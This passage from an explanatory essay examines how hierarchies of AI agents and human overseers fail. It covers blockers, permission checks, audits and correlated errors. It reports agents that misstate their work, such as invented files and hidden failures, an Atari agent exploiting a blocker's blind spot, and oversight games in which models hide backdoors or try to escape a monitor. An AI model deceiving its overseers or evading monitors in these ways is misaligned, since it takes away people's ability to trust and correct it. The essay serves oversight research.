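Critch and Krueger also cite work that treats human intervention as a separate module. In *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Abel, Salvatier and colleagues describe a "protocol program" that sits between an agent and its environment. It can block actions, change rewards or alter what the agent observes without access to the agent's inner workings, so a company could replace the agent and keep the program. Abel and colleagues prove that if a person's estimate of every action's value is within some margin of error, the program can block bad actions without ever blocking the best one, and every action it allows is at most four times that margin worse than the best. With estimates accurate to within $100, no single purchase could be more than $400 worse than the best available, though the losses from a series of poor purchases could still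 add up. Their experiments used a program in place of a person because involving a real person would have taken too much work.

In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues tried the idea with real people. They wanted an agent to learn without causing any catastrophes. Ordinary RL cannot do this because the agent learns to avoid a bad action by trying it. They used three Atari games and defined a catastrophe in each: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. Without oversight, the agent caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

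For the first 4.5 hours, one of the researchers watched every frame of a slowed-down game. When the agent was about to cause a catastrophe, the person substituted a safe action and the agent received a penalty. The researchers then trained a classifier, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions. They set a low threshold for blocking, since a missed catastrophe was worse than a false alarm. The Blocker replaced the person for 12 to 24 hours of play at full speed.

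In Pong and Space Invaders, the agents caused no catastrophes and still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker also worked on agents it had not been trained with, including one that had previously been rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. Other agents, which Saunders and colleagues penalised for catastrophes but did not block, never stopped causing them. The Pong agent kept forgetting that the forbidden zone was bad and had to relearn it, whereas a Blocker that stays in place doesn't depend on the agent's memory.

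Road Runner was harder because dying at the right moment let the agent repeat the easy first level and score more points. An early Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker failed to prevent this, apparently because the position looked so different from its training examples. With this Blocker, the agent died an average of 0.002 times per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight.

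The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in their own labels for the 20,000 training frames. The retrained Blocker cut the rate to one death per 10,000 frames, a fiftieth of the rate without oversight. The agent had found the Blocker's blind spot by searching at random for higher scores, not by planning to deceive anyone. An agent that trains against a fixed overseer for long enough may do the same, whether the overseer is a classifier or a person with predictable habits.

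### Why safer agents make labels dearer

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time needed to train a Blocker with a simple formula:

$$C = t \times \rho \times N.$$

Here $t$ is the time a person takes per observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and $N$ is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs. In Pong, a person took 0.8 seconds per observation, one observation in 166 was catastrophic, and the Blocker needed 120 catastrophic examples. Multiplying these gives 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours, of human time.

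The new Pong agent took little human time to supervise because it kept trying to enter the forbidden zone at the bottom of the screen. Once it had learned to avoid the zone, $\rho$ rose to about 100,000. If the researchers had started with an agent that avoided the zone this reliably, collecting the same 120 examples for even this simple rule would have taken about 110 days of watching around the clock, or 333 eight-hour working days.

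The same thing would happen to the purchasing company. If one purchase in 100 is bad and a review takes a minute, finding 120 bad examples takes 200 hours. If the agents improve until only one in 10,000 is bad, finding the same number takes 20,000 hours, about a year's work for ten people. Even if the company reviewed all 20,000 purchases its agents make each day, it would find only two bad ones a day and need 60 days to collect 120. The company would also have good reason to spend less on reviewing such reliable agents. The remaining mistakes would then be the hardest to learn from and the least likely to be found.

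Saunders and colleagues suggest letting agents seek out dangers early, perhaps in simulation, so that examples of danger arrive while they are still common. They also suggest having a person watch only when the agent approaches unfamiliar or dangerous situations. In some settings, the system could block any unfamiliar action and send it to a person to judge later, which is close to escalation in HHL. But the method for deciding when to call the person must never miss a new kind of catastrophe, and a rule based on the agent's confidence would miss some.

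### Automating the intervention

These Atari results are now mostly of historical interest. The agents learned the games from scratch, whereas a current language model has already been trained on a lot of text about contracts and fraud. A Blocker built on such a model would probably need far fewer than 120 examples. That would reduce $N$ but not $\rho$, which still rises as the agents become safer.

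More recent work in robotics has automated a different part of the overseer's job, deciding when and how to intervene. In *UniIntervene++*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm on five tasks, including inserting a USB plug and folding a towel. A second learning system decides when to let the robot's own policy act, when to steer the arm back towards a successful demonstration, and when to run a programmed routine for the task. This system is rewarded for success at the task, with small penalties for intervening and for taking a long time. It also regularly leaves the robot without help for a while to test how much the robot can now do alone. A person can still take over if something looks unsafe.

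After training, the robots succeeded in 89.67 percent of trials, compared with 83.67 percent for HIL-SERL, an earlier method in which a human operator corrects the robot throughout. The share of training steps under human control fell from 54.03 to 0.77 percent. As the robot improved, its own policy also controlled it more of the time, with the share rising from 36 to 91 percent on a task that involved moving a ring.

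However, the robot was still under automated or human control for 56 percent of training steps across the five tasks, about the same share as the human operator had with HIL-SERL. When Lin and colleagues removed the programmed routines, success fell to zero on both tasks they tested. Some of the human work had therefore moved from correcting the robot to preparing the demonstrations and routines. A purchasing company could shift work in the same way where it knows the right procedure in advance, but it would have no routine for an unfamiliar kind of contract clause.

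The 0.77 percent also leaves out time spent watching. A person serving as the backstop has to notice the danger before taking over, so they may spend much longer watching than controlling the system. Training took between 29 and 131 minutes per task, so one person could watch all of it, but one person could not watch a purchasing fleet that runs all year.

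## Checking that the oversight works

Critch and Krueger expect research on hierarchies to make AI systems more capable whether or not it makes them safer. They give four reasons why it might not improve safety. A company might put too few people in the hierarchy, or those people might not understand what the systems are doing, lack the motivation to think about unprecedented catastrophes, or feel uncomfortable raising their concerns. The purchasing company could have all four problems and still get its cartons on time, so it would have to check for these problems deliberately.

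### Too few people

Critch and Krueger warn that an institution might leave people out to work faster or to avoid accountability. Coding agents show how strong the desire for speed is. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask by default for permission to run commands or change files. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97 percent of these requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skipped them. In August 2026, Anthropic made the default for most subscribers an automated check that blocks actions it classifies as dangerous. After a block, Claude Code usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user. It returns to manual approvals after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Business customers who adopted the automated check produced about 25 percent more code changes.

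Most of the commands were probably harmless, so a 97 percent approval rate doesn't prove that people were careless. Anthropic therefore paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding project and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 143 of these commands (13.6 percent), while the automated check stopped 937 (89 percent). The check missed only six of the commands that the testers stopped, so using both would have stopped 943.

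The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, and the result supports a product change that Anthropic wanted to make. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a less favorable earlier test, in which the check missed 17 percent of 52 real cases where an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The company conceded that the check was arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviews every action carefully.

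Still, the evidence complicates the first warning, because removing people from a node where they only click "approve" may reduce safety only slightly, though it also removes somebody who could answer for the decision. Users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude Code showed them, compared with 3 percent of individual requests. This suggests asking people to make fewer, larger decisions. A purchasing manager might do more good by reviewing next month's packaging plan than by approving each carton order.

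### Reports that don't match the work

Critch and Krueger's second warning is about legibility. They see no clear way to keep the reports that HHL relies on from becoming rationalisations. Suppose a company trains its agents to write better reports by rewarding them when managers are satisfied. A manager can tell whether a report is clear and plausible, but usually not whether it describes what happened. An agent might choose a supplier because that supplier's website loaded first, then report that it compared delivery times. If the manager likes the explanation, the training rewards the agent for giving it.

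Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, define this kind of failure by comparing the report with the work. Let $g$ be the goal, $\tau$ the full record of what the agent did, and $R_f$ its final report. The function $\Phi$ is 1 if the goal appears to have been met and 0 if not. Upward deception occurs when

$$\Phi(R_f, g) > \Phi(\tau, g),$$

meaning that the report indicates success and the record shows failure. The definition doesn't require any intention to deceive.

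Guo and colleagues gave 11 models 200 tasks with obstacles such as broken tools and missing files. None of the instructions encouraged lying. When a model could not open the file it needed, the share of answers that did not mention this ranged from 27.5 percent for GPT-4.1 to 97.5 percent for Kimi K2. Some models invented a file and presented it as the one they had failed to download. Telling the models not to do this helped only a little. Newer models have replaced all 11, so the rates are out of date, but *DecepEval* (2026) similarly describes agents under pressure to report success that made unfinished work look finished.

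Reports can also go wrong without any one agent hiding a failure. In *EAIR*, Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026) simulated a sales office in which AI agents passed information from a meeting to a summary, then to a customer database, and eventually to an email to the customer. In one case, a finance manager was personally inclined to support an 18 percent discount that the pricing committee had not approved. The summary left out this qualification, the database listed the request as reviewed, and the email described the discount as approved. In 38 of 150 runs (25.3 percent), the final email misstated whether the company had approved the discount or submitted it for approval. The first summary misstated how firm the information was 94 percent of the time, but it got the decision itself wrong only 2 percent of the time. By the next step, 29 percent of the database entries had the decision wrong.

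In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found that showing people the whole record isn't enough to ensure they catch mistakes. They ran three studies with 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company. In the first, people used a web agent that displayed its steps and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six of them, the agent guessed the child's price because it could not find it, and only three of the six people noticed.

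The second study compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. People recognised 39 percent of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the steps, 52 percent when shown a written explanation linked to evidence, and 65 percent when shown a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The ranking is tentative because the tasks differed between the three types of summary. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable.

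In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the checklist into a new interface and compared it with the original. Each person judged four answers with each version, two right and two wrong. They judged 77.1 percent correctly with the new interface and 72.9 percent with the old one, a difference of only two answers out of 48. The new interface helped people find errors about 40 seconds faster. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface, compared with 3.6 with the old one. The researchers had prepared the checklists by hand from the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met got a green tick.

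A more promising approach is to leave the agent's account out of the decision. Anthropic gives its automated check the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands, but withholds the agent's explanations because Anthropic worried that they could lead the check to a bad decision. A purchasing supervisor could look at the contract and the supplier's quote before reading the agent's reasons for signing. This works less well when the raw record is too long or technical for a person to follow.

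### Attention and motivation

Critch and Krueger's third warning is about people who could think about unprecedented catastrophes but have no strong motivation to do so. Recent studies measure whether people keep paying attention even to ordinary errors. In Anthropic's experiment, testers stopped about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. A reviewer who checks one purchase a minute would reach 50 within the first hour.

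Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced software developers about how they supervise coding agents. Most never watched an agent's reasoning while it worked. When they reviewed the result, they often relied on one of four shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done.
- They accepted code because it passed its tests.
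- They skimmed the output for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know well.

The last shortcut is the most worrying for HHL, because agents are supposed to escalate unfamiliar cases. But the developers mostly gave their agents small tasks, so skipping live monitoring may have been sensible. One developer, whose code was part of a larger system, read every line. Twelve of the 17 developers worked for the same company as the researchers, and the interviews took place in mid-2025.

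*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that overseeing agents wears away the abilities the overseer needs. People who stop doing a task themselves lose practice, and then have to take over in the rare cases that require the most skill. The decline could also feed back into training. If a tired manager approves whatever reads smoothly, and the company trains its agents on those approvals, the agents learn to write smooth reports that invite less scrutiny. The paper argues that we can't count on people adapting to agents as they did to search engines, because agents act on their own instead of leaving the user to act on results, and are changing too quickly for people to catch up. The argument is plausible, but much of its evidence about AI agents comes from early studies and people's own reports.

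The paper's proposed remedies include breaks, rotation between tasks, and regular practice without AI. A manager could also record a decision before seeing the agent's recommendation. Companies should stop rewarding overseers for the number of cases they process, and nobody should oversee work they benefit from. These measures might make managers more alert, but an alert manager could still spend the whole day reviewing carton prices. To address Critch and Krueger's warning, a company would probably have to give somebody the time and the explicit duty to consider the worst the whole fleet could do.

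### Concerns that people keep to themselves

Suppose a purchasing clerk suspects that agents at many companies are buying up an ingredient that farmers need for fertiliser. She might say nothing, because the idea sounds far-fetched and her manager is proud of the savings. Her silence would be an example of the fourth warning. Critch and Krueger want people at the nodes in HHL to be punished if they fail in their responsibilities. That gives the clerk a reason to be careful, but also a reason to keep quiet if she approved some of the purchases herself.

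Evidence from AI agents suggests that power can distort a review even when the facts are available. In another of Ma and colleagues' simulations, an AI reviewer had to find the cause of an incident that was the company's own fault, but someone in the company blamed an outside supplier. The reviewer publicly blamed the supplier in 1.7 percent of runs when the claim came from an intern, and in 20 percent when it came from a vice-president with power over the reviewer. It also opened fewer of the relevant records when the claim came from the vice-president.

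A smaller test of 48 runs varied the person's title and their power over the reviewer separately. Power raised the error rate by 25 points, whether the person was an engineer or a vice-president, but title alone did not raise it. With so few runs, the effect of power could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The result is also only indirect evidence about clerks, because the reviewers were AI systems with no careers to protect.

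A repaired version required an independent check of the evidence before the reviewer's finding became official, and this removed the false blame in all 20 runs. A company could also give the clerk a way to report concerns to someone outside her chain of command, so that her manager doesn't decide whether anyone else hears of them.

### How warnings get lost

Even if everybody is fairly reliable, a long chain loses many warnings. As an illustration, suppose an agent recognises and reports a real danger with probability 0.9, and each of two intermediate levels passes the report on with probability 0.9. If these events are independent, the chance that the person at the top hears of the danger is

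$$0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.729,$$

or about 73 percent. To get 90 percent of warnings to the top, each step would have to be about 96.5 percent reliable. That would be hard for supervisors who can pass up only a tenth of the questions they receive, because a warning has to compete with routine questions for a place.

In the theoretical model in *Horizontal or Vertical?* (2026), a hierarchy relieves the decision-maker at the top but moves the bottleneck to an intermediary, who has to divide limited attention among everyone else. Using another theoretical model, Zino, Ye and Anderson (2026) found in *Assessing performance tradeoffs in hierarchical organizations using a diffusive coupling model* that networks which coordinate quickly are worse at passing up information from their lower layers. But extra steps can also correct mistakes, as in the sales office simulation, where later steps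 caught 60 of the 96 handoff errors before they reached the customer.

The 73 percent figure assumes that the three levels make independent errors, which is false if they share blind spots. Suppose all three run on the same model and fail to recognise the same 10 percent of dangers. The other 90 percent then reach the top, because each level passes on everything the agent reports. That is more than 73 percent, but the hierarchy now misses the same kinds of danger every time. Double-checking also no longer helps. If a supervisor inspects the agent's work directly, the two together miss only 1 percent of dangers when their errors are independent, but still miss 10 percent when they share a blind spot.

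Shared errors are common in practice. *Harnessing Disagreement* (2026) describes a test of two AI triage agents on 82,332 cases. Each was wrong a little under 20 percent of the time. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong in 3.8 percent of cases, but both were wrong in 13.4 percent. The agents agreed in about 91 percent of the cases where the system dangerously underestimated the risk, so asking for help only when they disagreed would have missed those cases. One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when their answers matched.

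Using models from different companies may not solve the problem. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, while the typical figure for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more alike among accurate models and among models from the same developer, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities improve. Similar errors are another reason to put people at some of the nodes, although a person who sees only the agent's account may repeat the agent's mistake.

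### When the overseer is weaker

The agents discussed so far have been unreliable but not hostile. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied a harder case, in which a weaker model oversees a stronger one that is trying to defeat it. They called the overseer the Guard and its opponent the Houdini, and had language models play both roles in four games. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a secret killer among them. In Debate, a judge decides between two models arguing opposite sides. In Backdoor Code, one model hides malicious behaviour in a program and another looks for it. In Wargames, an AI system tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to stop it.

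Engels and colleagues rated the players with Elo scores, which come from chess. If the Guard has a score of $E_G$ and the Houdini $E_H$, the Guard's chance of winning is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}.$$

They then estimated how skill at each game rises with a model's general ability, which they measured with a public ranking of chatbots. They used these estimates to calculate the chance that oversight succeeds in a chain, where a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance is the product of the chances at each step, as with the warnings.

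For a final model 400 points above the first Guard in general ability, the best chain succeeded 51.7 percent of the time in Debate, 13.5 percent in Mafia, 10.0 percent in Backdoor Code and 9.4 percent in Wargames. The Debate result is close to chance, because a judge who guesses is right half the time.

Adding steps helps only when the game favours the Guard. Suppose that skill at the game rises point for point with general ability, and that equally able players have equal chances. A Guard facing a Houdini 400 points stronger then wins 9.1 percent of the time. Splitting the gap into two steps of 200 gives the Guard a 24 percent chance at each step, but a 5.8 percent chance of winning both. If the game instead gives the Guard a 400-point advantage, the Guard wins 50 percent of the time with one step and wins both of two steps 58 percent of the time.

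These figures aren't failure rates for HHL. Engels and colleagues simulated only single steps, and they warn that the steps in a real chain may depend on one another. They told the models to be deceptive, whereas most purchasing agents would probably just make mistakes. In their chain, weaker models oversee stronger ones, while an HHL supervisor may be at least as capable as the agents below it. No people took part in the oversight. The finding most relevant to human nodes is that Guards generally did better as they became more capable, but a purchasing manager doesn't improve when the company upgrades its agents.

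### Planted problems and random audits

A company can measure some of these failures directly, for example by planting known problems at the bottom of the hierarchy and counting how many reach the right person. The purchasing company might slip 100 contracts with a harmful clause into its agents' work, with a safeguard that prevents anyone from really signing them. If 73 reach the manager who should see them, the true rate is probably between about 64 and 81 percent. Tracing the other 27 would show the level at which each one was lost. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends planting errors to check human overseers too, with a break or retraining for people who miss them, but warns that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance.

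AI systems can help with the tracing. Ma and colleagues gave an auditing agent the records of 100 simulated runs, 44 of which contained a planted failure, and it flagged all 44. It also reported problems in 33 of the other 56 runs. Some of those problems may have been real, so someone would have to sort through the reports. After the researchers repaired the simulated workplaces, the planted type of failure occurred in 3 of 100 new runs. But each workplace had only 20 new runs, and no failures in 20 runs is still compatible with a failure rate of up to 14 percent.

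Planted problems cover only the dangers that somebody thought of. A real danger may look unlike any of them, just as the Atari agent found a gap in its Blocker's training examples. Planted problems may also be easier to recognise than real ones, and people or agents who learn what the tests look like could pass them without becoming more careful.

The other method is to audit random decisions. For each purchase sampled, an auditor compares the original contract, payment and delivery with what the company wanted, without relying on any supervisor's summary. This can find confident errors that no agent escalated. If a share $p$ of purchases is bad, the chance that $n$ random purchases are all good is $(1-p)^n$. With $p = 0.01$, this falls below 5 percent at 299 purchases. The company therefore needs about 300 sampled purchases with no errors to be 95 percent confident that its error rate is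 below 1 percent.

At ten minutes each, 300 audits would take 50 hours, which is manageable for a company with 20,000 purchases a day. But an error rate just below 1 percent would still mean almost 200 bad purchases a day. The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises every bad purchase. If the auditor misses half of them, the company can conclude from 300 clean samples only that the rate is below about 2 percent. The company would have to repeat the audits after changing the model, because the old samples came from a different system.

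Random audits provide very little evidence about rare catastrophes. If one purchase in a million is catastrophic, the company can expect one about every 50 days, but a sample of 300 has a 0.03 percent chance of including one. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below one in a million, the company would need about 3 million clean samples, which would mean checking every purchase for 150 days. Even checking every purchase could miss the fertiliser shortage, because each purchase that contributed to it might look sensible.
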